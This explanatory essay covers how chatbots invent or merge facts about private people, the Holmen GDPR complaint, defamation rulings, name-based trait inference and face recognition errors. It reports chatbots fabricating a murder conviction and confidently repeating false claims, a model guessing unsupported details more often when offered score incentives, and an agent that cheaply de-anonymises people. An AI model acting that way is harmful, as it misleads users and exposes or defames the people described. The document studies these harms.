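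Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, agree that models copy errors from their training text, but point out that post-training removes some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This helps private people less. Many pages debunk a famous conspiracy theory, and the people who rate a model's answers are likely to recognise it, but they won't know whether a private person stole from a shop.

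The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has drafted advice on false and outdated sources. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend that developers scrape official, well-maintained sources where possible, record when they scraped the data, and check random samples for factual accuracy. Official sources would help Telfer if the crawler reached the court's record of the dismissal. The date of scraping would help less, because an article scraped yesterday may describe the events of 2015. Random checks can reveal that a website is generally unreliable, but they will almost never find an isolated error about one person.

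### Reading the right page, and the wrong namesake

Misreading matters more now that many products search the web before they answer. OpenAI referred the Canadian regulators to an outside study in which ChatGPT added invented content to 3 per cent of its summaries of supplied documents, the lowest rate among leading services. The regulators gave this figure little weight because they had asked about personal information. The figure is more relevant to misreading, since it suggests how often a chatbot of that period could go wrong even with the right text available. When GPT-4 searched the web, it also listed links that a user could check, which is an advantage over answering from training alone.

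In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) took the names of 995 of the most-viewed people on English Wikipedia and wrote short texts about ordinary people with those names. They asked three newer models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna) to label each person's occupation, age and country using only the text. Some texts contradicted what the models had learned about the celebrity, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. No model replaced the details in these texts with the celebrity's. Real web pages are longer and messier, but this is good evidence that current models follow a clear statement when the text contains one.

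The results changed when the text left the details out, as in "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". The right label was then "cannot determine", which Claude and Gemini gave every time. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's occupation in 17.0 per cent of cases, age group in 14.9 per cent and country in 6.8 per cent. It never did so for invented names. Of the 359 labels it supplied, 354 were true of the celebrity, but it was a mistake to apply them to whoever the text described.

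Many human readers would also assume that a sentence about Sheryl Crow meant the singer. This assumption is more dangerous for someone who shares a name with a well-known criminal. Adding one sentence to the prompt warning that the person might only share a celebrity's name reduced the rate to zero.

When Wang and Song changed one letter of each celebrity's name, the models noted the resemblance in 66 to 95 per cent of cases but rarely went on to give the celebrity's details. GPT-5.6 Luna did so only about 1 per cent of the time, and the other two models never did.

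### Recognising names that nobody has

A model could avoid filling gaps by declining to answer whenever a name is unfamiliar, but only if it can identify unfamiliar names. Wang and Song also showed the models each name on its own, told them not to guess, and asked whether they recognised it as the name of a specific real person.

| Model | Recognised the celebrities | Said it recognised invented names |
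|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7 per cent | 5.1 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5 per cent | 14.5 per cent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8 per cent | 19.9 per cent |

Some of these answers may have been correct. Wang and Song matched each invented name to a celebrity's region and gender, and discarded it only if it belonged to someone fairly prominent in Wikidata. A model might therefore have learned about a less prominent person with that name. This probably cannot explain why Gemini's rate was four times Claude's on the same names.

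Calling an unknown name familiar is also a smaller error than making up a biography. Gemini's answers described a fifth of the invented names as familiar, but they gave none of these people an occupation, age or country when a text left those details out. However, the prompt for that task included an instruction to use only the text, which a user who types "Who is Nora Telfer?" does not give.

### A floor on errors from facts that appear once

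Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining itself pushes a model to guess facts it has not learned, even if its training data contains no errors. They start with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model that has not learned the date can only guess among 365 days.

Their argument uses a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. In a corpus with ten statements about birthdays, five might be about a film star, three about a footballer, and one each about two private people. Two of the ten statements concern someone whose birthday appears only once, so the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20 per cent. Turing's method therefore estimates a 20 per cent chance that the next statement from the same source will be about somebody new, since if new people have kept appearing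 so far, more probably will.

Suppose users ask about each person's birthday in proportion to how often the source mentions it. About 20 per cent of the questions will be about people whose birthdays are not in the corpus. The model learned from text that gives dates, so it answers these questions with a date too, and that date will be wrong 364 times in 365. Its error rate is therefore close to 20 per cent, even though everything it learned was true.

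These errors fall on people whom the corpus leaves out. The number of facts that appear only once in the corpus indicates how many such people there are. A model could in principle learn every one of those facts, but in practice it will also miss many of them. In the experiments on Enron emails, models recovered only 0.2 per cent of the addresses that appeared once.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

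error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *E* is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays) and *N* is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It covers all the answers to which the model gives more than a 1-in-364 chance, and is the difference between their total probability in the model and their total probability in the source of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

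The term containing *N* makes the guarantee useless for a small corpus. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and a δ of zero, the minimum is as follows.

| Birthday statements in the corpus | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | None |
| 1 million | 7.7 per cent |
| 100 million | 18.0 per cent |

The proof also assumes that every training statement is true, that each question has one right answer that can be written only one way, and that the right answers are random and unrelated to each other. Errors in the corpus would only raise the error rate. The randomness assumption can be loosened somewhat. *Innovation* (2026) restates an earlier version of the result, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, that allows some unseen statements to be more likely to be true than others, as long as the difference stays within a fixed factor.

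Calibration is the easiest assumption for a developer to avoid. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is poorly calibrated (it has a large δ). Post-training can also make a model less calibrated, as it did with GPT-4. The floor therefore applies to a model fresh from pretraining and does not show that a finished chatbot must invent facts about people.

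### Why chatbots still guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after post-training because of how developers grade them. They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday scores an average of 1/365 of a point, while one that answers "I don't know" scores zero. Developers who choose the version with the higher score will therefore tend to choose one that guesses.

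They propose that each question state how confident a model should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90 per cent, the penalty is 9 points, and guessing a birthday has an expected score of

1/365 − 9 × 364/365 ≈ −8.97

"I don't know" still scores zero, so it becomes the better answer.

Wang and Song's experiment gives this explanation some support. When they told GPT-5.6 Luna that it would earn a bonus for every specific label, the share of texts for which it supplied the celebrity's occupation rose from 17.0 to 29.3 per cent. When they said that they would drop annotators with low accuracy, the share rose to 25.7 per cent, so a demand for accuracy also made the model less careful about what the text supported. Claude and Gemini barely changed under either instruction, so developers can evidently train models to resist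 such incentives. The experiment tested only incentives written into a prompt, and incentives in training may work differently.

### The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It added that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder his third son.

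None of this had happened. According to the *Complaint* (2025) by noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation that represents Holmen, nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one. The mixture of true and false frightened him. "Some think that there is no smoke without fire", he said in a statement carried by the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

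ChatGPT's story about Holmen was never true, so outdated information cannot be the cause. A misread web page is unlikely, because noyb says OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT after Holmen asked his question. Copying would require a page that accused him of the murders, and no such page is known.

Merging is harder to rule out. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that a later version of ChatGPT answered the same question with a list of male business owners called Arve Holmen and a statement that it was unclear whether they were the same person. So he has near-namesakes, but none is known to have killed anyone. The model could also have attached his name to details from a real crime involving someone with a different name.

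Gap-filling fits this case best. A press report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* suggests that the model invented an answer because its data had a gap. The argument about birthdays explains why a model might invent something about a man who barely appeared in its training data, but not why it invented a murder. Birthdays are spread over the whole year, whereas very few fathers kill their children, so a calibrated model should almost never guess that a given father did.

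The wording of the question may have made an answer about a crime more likely. When a web page explains who a private person is, it is often because something terrible happened to that person, and the answer began with the claim that Holmen had "gained attention due to a tragic event". Neowin also suggests that the pattern came from crime stories in the training data, but calls this speculation.

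A gap also doesn't explain the true details. The corpus may have contained some text about Holmen's family, in which case the model combined memorized facts with invented details. Or the true details may have matched by chance, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and many families have three children. People are also more likely to complain about a false story that happens to match some details of their lives, so publicized cases will contain more coincidences than a random sample would.

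The public record is not enough to settle this. It contains one ChatGPT answer, with the date and the link to the conversation blacked out, and Holmen's account of his life. It does not show how often ChatGPT gave the same answer or what OpenAI's training data held about him. OpenAI could help settle the question by searching that data for his unusual full name and by checking whether the old model gave "Trondheim" a higher probability after his name than after similar invented names.

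Even OpenAI might not be able to find everything its training data contains about a person. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a separate complaint by someone who had asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used in training. OpenAI replied that it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but had no index of people and could not find every mention of someone. It found no trace of that person's email address. A search for Holmen's name would miss a forum post by an unnamed father of three boys in Trondheim.

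### Where the complaint stands

noyb filed Holmen's complaint with the Norwegian regulator on 20 March 2025. It directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Dublin office has no real power over the model and that Norway should therefore handle the case. It went to Ireland anyway. The case log kept by noyb shows that the Irish Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by 30 June 2025. The log has no later entry, and in November 2026 it still listed the complaint as pending.

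noyb filed an earlier complaint, about a wrong date of birth, in Austria in April 2024, and it also moved to Ireland. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and it was still pending late that year. Neither complaint's log records a decision on whether OpenAI broke the law.

### Whether a false answer is personal data

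Both complaints rely on the accuracy duty in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which Norway also applies. noyb argues that OpenAI broke this rule because ChatGPT's answer about Holmen was false and OpenAI had not taken every reasonable step to prevent it.

That reasoning holds only if an invented statement is personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen calls this the harder question and answers that it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. No reader will learn anything about Nora Telfer from a story, written at a user's request, in which she robs a bank on the moon, but if the user asks who she is and gets a criminal record, the answer reads as information about a real woman.

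It seems right to draw the line at whether a statement appears to be factual. The law cannot exclude statements just because they are false, since a duty to correct inaccurate personal data would then have nothing to correct. But how factual a statement appears is a matter of degree, and a chatbot might present an invented conviction as fact in one conversation and as a guess in another.

### The model or its answers

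The next dispute is about what has to be accurate. *Development and deployment of AI models in a GDPR compliant way* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) sets out the view that a language model stores no personal data, so people's rights apply to what goes into an AI system and what comes out, but not to the model itself. On this view, Holmen could object to the answer but not demand changes to the model's weights.

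The Irish regulator asked the EDPB when a model counts as anonymous and so falls outside data protection law. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) decided that regulators must judge each model separately. According to *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it or that its outputs would contain personal data from its training. This test is hard for some models to pass, given the evidence that models memorize email addresses.

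However, the test is poorly suited to invented statements. Holmen was never convicted of murder, and the false claim that he was probably did not appear in the training data, so nobody could extract it in the test's sense. In theory, a model that had memorized nothing could qualify as anonymous and still generate false criminal accusations against everyone whose name a user typed in.

The EDPB's guidelines state that the accuracy principle applies to more than data collection. Developers should also consider "the final result of the AI training" and reduce the risk of incorrect output, and a model expected to produce personal data should comply with the principle. This supports noyb on the main point, since the accuracy of a model's answers matters even if its training data was accurate. But the EDPB adopted the text in July 2026 for public consultation, so it may still change, and it refers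 to minimising the risk rather than removing it.

Under the guidelines, an organisation that does not need to identify the people in its data does not have to gather more information just to answer their requests, unless they supply details that identify them. This rule gives some support to OpenAI's position that it has no index of people, but it would be a weak defence against Holmen, who supplied both his name and the false answer.

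### Disclaimers

ChatGPT carries a notice that it can make mistakes, and OpenAI's terms warn that its output may not accurately reflect real people. noyb treats this warning as an admission that OpenAI cannot comply with the law. An EDPB task force on ChatGPT had already concluded that warnings help users avoid misinterpreting the output but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*.

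Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that OpenAI had failed to meet accuracy requirements with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Under the federal statute, information must be only as accurate as its purpose requires, so an error in a wedding speech matters less than one in the assessment of a housing application. Users therefore need to know how far they can trust an answer, and the regulators found that OpenAI had not made this clear. Its notice about accuracy was in small grey type at the bottom of the screen, away from the answer. When the investigators questioned a false claim that an academic had worked on a project, ChatGPT repeated it confidently.

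OpenAI had never measured how accurate the two models were about people, so it could not have given users a figure. In its general tests, GPT-4 was 70 to 80 per cent accurate, depending on the subject, and GPT-3.5 scored 19 points lower on average. OpenAI fairly objected that these percentages did not cover personal information or represent the system as a whole, but in doing so it conceded that nobody had checked the models' accuracy about people. OpenAI also told the regulators that it was retiring both models, and the investigation did not assess their successors.

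Better warnings would therefore partly meet the Canadian objection, but the European task force held that no warning is enough by itself. The European position takes more account of the person the answer describes. Telfer's landlord could learn from a notice that the answer may contain errors, but not that the prison sentence is one of them.

### Blocking and correcting

People can ask OpenAI to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, applicants must prove their identity, link to the relevant conversations and explain what is wrong. OpenAI then weighs their privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It relies on the evidence they send because it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts".

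Telfer would do fairly well under this procedure because she could send the court's dismissal, and OpenAI gives particular weight to authoritative sources. Someone accused of an invented crime has a harder task, because there was no trial and so there is no ruling to send. A certificate showing no criminal record might work instead. Vaguer falsehoods, such as a claim that colleagues distrusted her, would be almost impossible to disprove with documents.

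A successful request removes the information but does not correct it. If ChatGPT stops mentioning the theft charge, it also stops short of saying that the court dismissed it, so a landlord who finds the old article elsewhere still doesn't know about the dismissal. Removal is closer to a complete remedy for Holmen, because the murders never happened and there is no true version that people need to hear.

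Whether removal satisfies the GDPR depends on where the personal data is. The regulation allows an organisation to erase or correct inaccurate data. If the personal data is only in the answer, reliably blocking that answer looks like erasure. If personal data is also in the model, the block leaves it there, and the limits of current unlearning methods make it hard to remove. noyb wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output about Holmen and fine-tune the model until its results about him are accurate. It also asks for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggests a fine.

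According to the press report on the case, the false answers about Holmen appear to have stopped, but he and noyb fear the information remains inside the model. That fear would be reasonable if the model had learned the story from a page. If it generated the story without a source, there may be no stored account of the murders to delete, only a tendency to write dramatic biographies for unfamiliar names. In that case, training it to be accurate about Holmen would not help the next person, while training it to answer "I don't know" might help them both.

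The Irish settlement with the person who had requested their training data offers little guidance on whether a filter is enough. OpenAI promised to filter that person's verified details out of future training runs. The complainant had said they were dissatisfied with an earlier reply, but did not respond when the Data Protection Commission asked whether they accepted the outcome. The Commission therefore treated the complaint as withdrawn and did not rule on the filter's adequacy.

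### Defamation in court

People can also sue for defamation when a false statement damages their reputation. In the leading US decision, a radio host, Mark Walters, lost his case over an answer from ChatGPT. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* describes how a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly replied that the complaint accused Walters of embezzlement.

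Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025, when Judge Tracie Cason granted the company summary judgment. She held that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings, a kind that European regulators considered inadequate. She also held that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and had no damages to recover. But Riehl had access to the real complaint and soon discovered the error. The ruling may not apply to a landlord who asks about a stranger and has nothing to compare the answer with.

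Proving fault is especially hard for public figures in America, who must show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This rule fits newspapers better than chatbots, because an editor can know what a story says but no employee reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who is suing Google over statements by its AI tools, has proposed a theory to get around this problem. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls the theory "sensational" and describes it as a chatbot allegedly informing on its own maker.

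A chatbot's statements about its maker are poor evidence of what the maker knew, because a model that can generate false accusations against Starbuck can also generate a false confession by Google. A record showing that someone reported a false answer and that the company let it continue would be much stronger evidence.

German courts have been less sympathetic to the companies. Forrester (2026) reports in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* that two of them now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. Under that approach, a company cannot defend itself by saying it only repeated what other websites had published. This matters most when a model merges people who share a name, because each website may have been right about the person it described and only the combined answer is false.

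The Hangzhou Internet Court in China took an approach closer to the American one, in a case that did not involve anyone's reputation. According to Cai, a chatbot gave a student wrong information about a university campus, insisted it was right and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The student sued for compensation. The court held that an AI is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the company, and that the company was liable only if it was at fault. The court dismissed the claim because the company had warned users about the system's limits and taken steps against hallucinations, and the student had shown no actual harm.

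These decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the courts answered different questions. The German rulings concern whether an AI answer is the company's own statement. OpenAI and the Chinese company won largely on fault and harm. A court could accept that an answer is the company's own speech and still refuse damages because the company took reasonable care or nobody believed the answer.

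Holmen would have particular trouble showing harm, because defamation generally requires that a false statement reach someone other than its subject, and he typed the question himself. The damage noyb describes would follow if the story leaked or ChatGPT repeated it to someone in his town. The GDPR's accuracy duty does not depend on whether anyone else has read the answer, so a complaint to a regulator fits his case better than a defamation suit.

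## Guessed traits and misidentified faces

A chatbot can guess Nora Telfer's ethnicity from her name, even if no web page states it, and a landlord who asks for the guess can turn her away because of it. That one output would both invade her privacy and disadvantage her ethnic group. Researchers call this kind of guessing trait inference. Staufer found that memorization depends on how much of the web is about a person, but trait inference works even on people the training corpus never mentions, because the model applies general knowledge from the corpus to whatever the user types in.

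### Eight traits from Reddit comments

Someone complained in a comment about commuting that they always got stuck at a junction, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 correctly inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is common.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was an early large test of how well language models infer personal traits from text. The researchers read 520 public Reddit profiles and labelled up to eight traits for each, then asked nine models to infer the same traits from the comments. GPT-4 did best, and its first guesses matched 85.5 per cent of the labels. It matched 97.8 per cent for sex, 86.2 per cent for location and 62.5 per cent for income, though only 40 profiles had a usable income label. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers.

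The researchers labeled the profiles by reading them, so these figures measure agreement with careful human readers, who could also be wrong about the writers. They also chose forums where people were likely to reveal such traits, and ordinary posts would probably reveal less.

Removing names and places helped only partly. After anonymization software deleted every location it detected, GPT-4 still identified about 55 per cent of locations correctly. The software worked best where people had stated a trait outright. An indirect clue such as "hook turn" would stay in the text because it is neither a name nor an address.

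Newer studies suggest that the amount of text matters a great deal. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that the model's first guess was right for 76.5 per cent of 2,166 inferred details, and that one of its three guesses was right for 94.3 per cent. The second figure overstates the model's ability when a question has few possible answers. With four options, three different random guesses include the right one 75 per cent of the time.

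Single posts reveal much less. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) used posts from 1,000 Twitter users who had reported their traits in a survey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed good at guessing these traits from one post mostly because it chose the most common answer. In a sample that is 80 per cent white, a model that always answers "white" is right 80 per cent of the time without inferring anything from the posts. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly refused to guess.

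A model with web search can gather the extra text itself. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a few details, such as a name and an employer, and compiles a profile. It took under ten minutes and $3 per person, and over 90 per cent of the facts it reported were accurate. The paper also describes how such an agent could identify an anonymous student. In its example, one post shows a conference's acceptance email with the name hidden, and another praises the food near campus and displays the writer's city. If the city has only one university, the conference's public list of papers may supply the name. Each page is harmless alone, but together they can identify the student, which legal scholars describe as a loss of practical obscurity.

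### Race and nationality from a name

Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, gave models the full names and counties of American voters who had stated their race when they registered. The main samples, from Florida and North Carolina, had 10,000 voters each, a quarter of them white, a quarter Black, a quarter Hispanic and a quarter Asian. The standard method for this task, known as BISG, combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live:

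P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a suburb is home to one in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and four in 10,000 of its white residents. The method then gives anyone in the suburb with that surname a 20 per cent chance of being Black, since the odds are 1 to 4. It will therefore tend to mislabel Black people who live in mostly white areas.

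The table gives the percentage of Florida voters whom each method classified correctly. The BISG figures come from a version that also uses first and middle names.

| Voters | Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | BISG |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.4 | 90.6 | 91.5 |
| Black | 81.7 | 48.9 | 67.0 |
| Hispanic | 92.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Asian | 72.8 | 51.2 | 60.4 |
| All | 83.8 | 70.5 | 78.0 |

GPT-4.1 mini misclassified about half of the Black and Asian voters but fewer than one in ten white voters. Newer models are not reliably better. GPT-6 Luna scored below the much older GPT-4o in all four states tested, and GPT-5.4 mini, when set to reason at length, classified 91 per cent of a balanced sample as white.

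Dasanaike attributes the ability to web text and other training documents, which often put full names beside ethnic, religious and national labels. The models also did well on invented names and on voter files that were never posted publicly, so they were not simply recalling individual voters. Scraped text is therefore a plausible source of the ability, but the study did not test this by changing a training corpus. Accurate text about who has which name is enough to produce the ability, even if the corpus contains no false statements or skew.

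The same method can also guess traits that can be more dangerous to reveal. Gemini identified the religious sect of 66.5 per cent of a sample of Lebanese voters. Its accuracy ranged from 97.2 per cent for Armenian Orthodox voters to 34.2 per cent for Greek Catholics, whose names are less distinctive. Among 131 elected Indian politicians, it distinguished members of Scheduled Castes from members of Scheduled Tribes 99.2 per cent of the time, but it may have drawn on training data about them instead of inferring the category from their names.

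In *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026), GPT-4.1 mini guessed a person's nationality from their name by listing famous people with similar names and taking a vote of their nationalities. It was right for 81.7 per cent of names across 99 nationalities, compared with 77.6 per cent for the best method that reasoned from the name directly. The same doubt applies to this result, because some of the test names belong to public figures, such as the Australian beach volleyball champion Natalie Cook, and the model could sometimes recall the person.

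The model was 83.9 per cent accurate for the most common third of nationalities and 79.6 per cent accurate for the rarest third. That small gap is weak evidence about people from countries with little presence online, because Inoshita had dropped 74 nationalities with fewer than 500 names and capped the rest at 800 names each. When the model was wrong, it often replaced a smaller group with a larger or more powerful neighbour, labelling Welsh people British, Taiwanese people Chinese and Belarusians Russian.

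### Why better accuracy does not remove the harm

Guessing a person's traits can expose them if the guess is right, and treats them as a typical member of a group they don't belong to if it is wrong. Of 1,000 Black voters in Florida, GPT-4.1 mini would label about 489 correctly and Gemini about 817. Switching to Gemini would therefore reduce the number of people given a wrong label by about 328, but it would also reveal the race of about 328 more people.

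Whether that is an improvement depends on what each outcome costs. If *a* is the share of correct guesses, *c* the harm of a correct one and *w* the harm of a wrong one, the average harm is

*a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

Higher accuracy reduces the expected harm only if a wrong guess does more harm than a correct one. For someone who hides their religion from a hostile government, a correct guess is far more harmful, so a more accurate model is more dangerous. A wrong guess is also hard to correct, because the obvious way to do so is to disclose the truth.

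The harm isn't inevitable, however. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. On average, the users were more curious than distressed. Most still found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because it was right and they wanted it hidden. They objected more to advertisers using the inferences than to the chatbot company doing so. Because the study was small and participants were looking at their own results, it is poor evidence of how people would feel if a landlord saw such inferences about them.

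Most people never see what a model guesses about them. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) built a tool for checking these guesses and used it to audit eight models.

Forbidding a model to guess people's traits would do more for privacy than for equality. Pagan and colleagues asked three models to pick the best ten of every hundred posts, using only the text. Black users' share of the chosen posts was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points lower than their share of the rejected ones. Much of this gap arose because the models favored certain content, such as news. After the team accounted for topic, length and similar features, the gap remained statistically significant only for Claude. When the models also had figures on likes and followers, telling them the users' race and other traits changed little.

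### Guesses that help to detect discrimination

Researchers have a good argument against banning all such guesses. Many records that could reveal discrimination, such as loan decisions or voter rolls, include names but not race, so nobody can measure the gap between groups without estimating race.

Accuracy matters more here, because wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose 70 per cent of white citizens vote and 60 per cent of Black citizens do. If a fifth of the people labelled Black are white, and a tenth of those labelled white are Black, the measured rates are 69 per cent for white citizens and 62 per cent for Black citizens, a gap of seven points instead of ten.

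Dasanaike found that language models estimated racial gaps in voter turnout and neighbourhood income more accurately than BISG did. The models partly avoided BISG's errors about Black voters in wealthier areas, but not its errors about Hispanic voters. But a researcher would be overconfident if they relied on margins of error calculated from a classifier trained on the model's labels. Those margins contained the true gap in only five of twelve cases for turnout and income, and in none of six for party registration.

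*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) surveys deeper doubts about whether names are a valid measure of social groups. For example, when a woman takes her husband's surname, the ethnicity guessed from her name can change even though her actual ethnicity hasn't. Such errors matter less if they cancel out across a large sample, which is one reason to allow the method for group averages but forbid it for decisions about individuals. Another is that a researcher can run the model locally and delete the labels afterwards, while a landlord making a decision about Telfer needs her individual label.

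### Two uses of a scraped photograph

Face recognition software converts each face into a vector and compares the vectors. Developers train it on many pictures of each person so that photographs of the same person produce similar vectors. The user then searches a gallery, a separate collection of known faces, for the faces whose vectors are closest to that of a new picture.

Scraped photographs can be used to train face recognition software or to fill the gallery it searches. In 2016 Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a training set of about ten million web photographs of nearly 100,000 people, which it withdrew in 2019. Those people had not agreed to be in it, and neither had the people whose faces CommonPool's blurring missed. A search can return people in the gallery, which puts them at risk, but not people whose pictures were used only for training. The people most at risk from a poor training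 set may be those it leaves out, because the software has had less training in telling them apart. Adding more Black faces to a training set could therefore reduce errors for Black people, but scraping those faces would mean taking more pictures without consent.

### Error rates by group

A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two images of the same person. The operator sets a threshold for how similar two vectors must be to count as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

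The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software. Its main study of differences between groups, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), examined 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by a factor of more than a hundred. In good-quality photographs, these rates were highest for people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were also generally higher for women than for men. False negative rates varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three. Some of the more accurate algorithms had much smaller differences between groups. Vendors have since replaced the algorithms tested, so these figures are not error rates for the software that police use in 2026.

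In a large gallery, even a low error rate can produce many false matches. Suppose a gallery contains a million people of the suspect's sex, age and race, and the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000. A search will produce about ten false matches, or about a hundred for a group with ten times the error rate.

Several algorithms developed in China did not have higher false positive rates for East Asian faces, which is the best clue to the cause. Their developers probably trained them on more East Asian faces, which would make training data a large part of the explanation. NIST did not test this, and a company's training photographs may come from customers or governments instead of the web. Poor lighting and cameras better explain many false negatives, but they cannot explain large differences in false positives among good photographs.

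### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. Kashmir Hill's *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), in the *New York Times*, describes how police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man who had not been there, for the theft.

An examiner with the Michigan State Police searched the state's photographs using a grainy still from the shop's security video, which showed a man in a baseball cap, and found Williams's driving-licence picture. The examiner's report warned that the match was an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest. Detroit police then put the picture in a line-up of six and showed it to a contractor who worked on the shop's security. She had not witnessed the theft, only watched the video, but she picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.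 When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face to show them it was someone else. Prosecutors dropped the case.

Scraped data played at most a small part in this, since the gallery came from government records. The software's training set may have made it worse at distinguishing Black men, but one mistaken match cannot establish that. The blurred image made an error more likely for anyone. If the thief's picture was not in the gallery, even a perfectly fair algorithm could only have listed innocent people.

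The line-up turned a weak lead into an arrest without adding independent evidence, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video and the contractor was judging the same resemblance. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest people based solely on a face search or on a line-up that follows directly from one. That rule would have protected Williams whatever data the developers had used to build the software.

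### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, is the clearest case of harm caused by the scraping itself. It has copied billions of photographs from websites and social media into a gallery that police can search. Its customers include US immigration enforcement, according to a July 2026 post in Techdirt's *clearview* archive.

Police photograph some groups more often than others, so a gallery of arrest photos exposes those groups to more false matches even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Clearview's broader gallery spreads that risk more widely, which may be an advantage. But it does so by including people whom police have never had a reason to photograph, and its size increases the number of lookalikes.

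Canadian regulators concluded in 2021 that Clearview had broken the law by collecting faces without consent. French, Italian and Greek regulators each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The regulators objected mainly to the collection, so a more accurate algorithm would not resolve their objection. Clearview has disputed that such laws apply to it, and fines are difficult to collect from a company with no European office.

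The British case raises the same question of reach. The UK regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. A tribunal overturned this in 2023 because the company served only foreign police and government bodies, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in 2025. The Court of Appeal scheduled the case for 19 to 21 October 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. The campaign group Privacy International argues that working for foreign police does not exempt a company.

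UK law can cover a foreign company that monitors the behaviour of people in Britain. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview denies its technology monitors behaviour and warns that a deletion order could end its business. The denial is weak if one search can gather pictures of someone from many places and years. The warning is easier to believe, since a face does not show where a person lives, so Clearview might have to delete far more than British photographs to comply.

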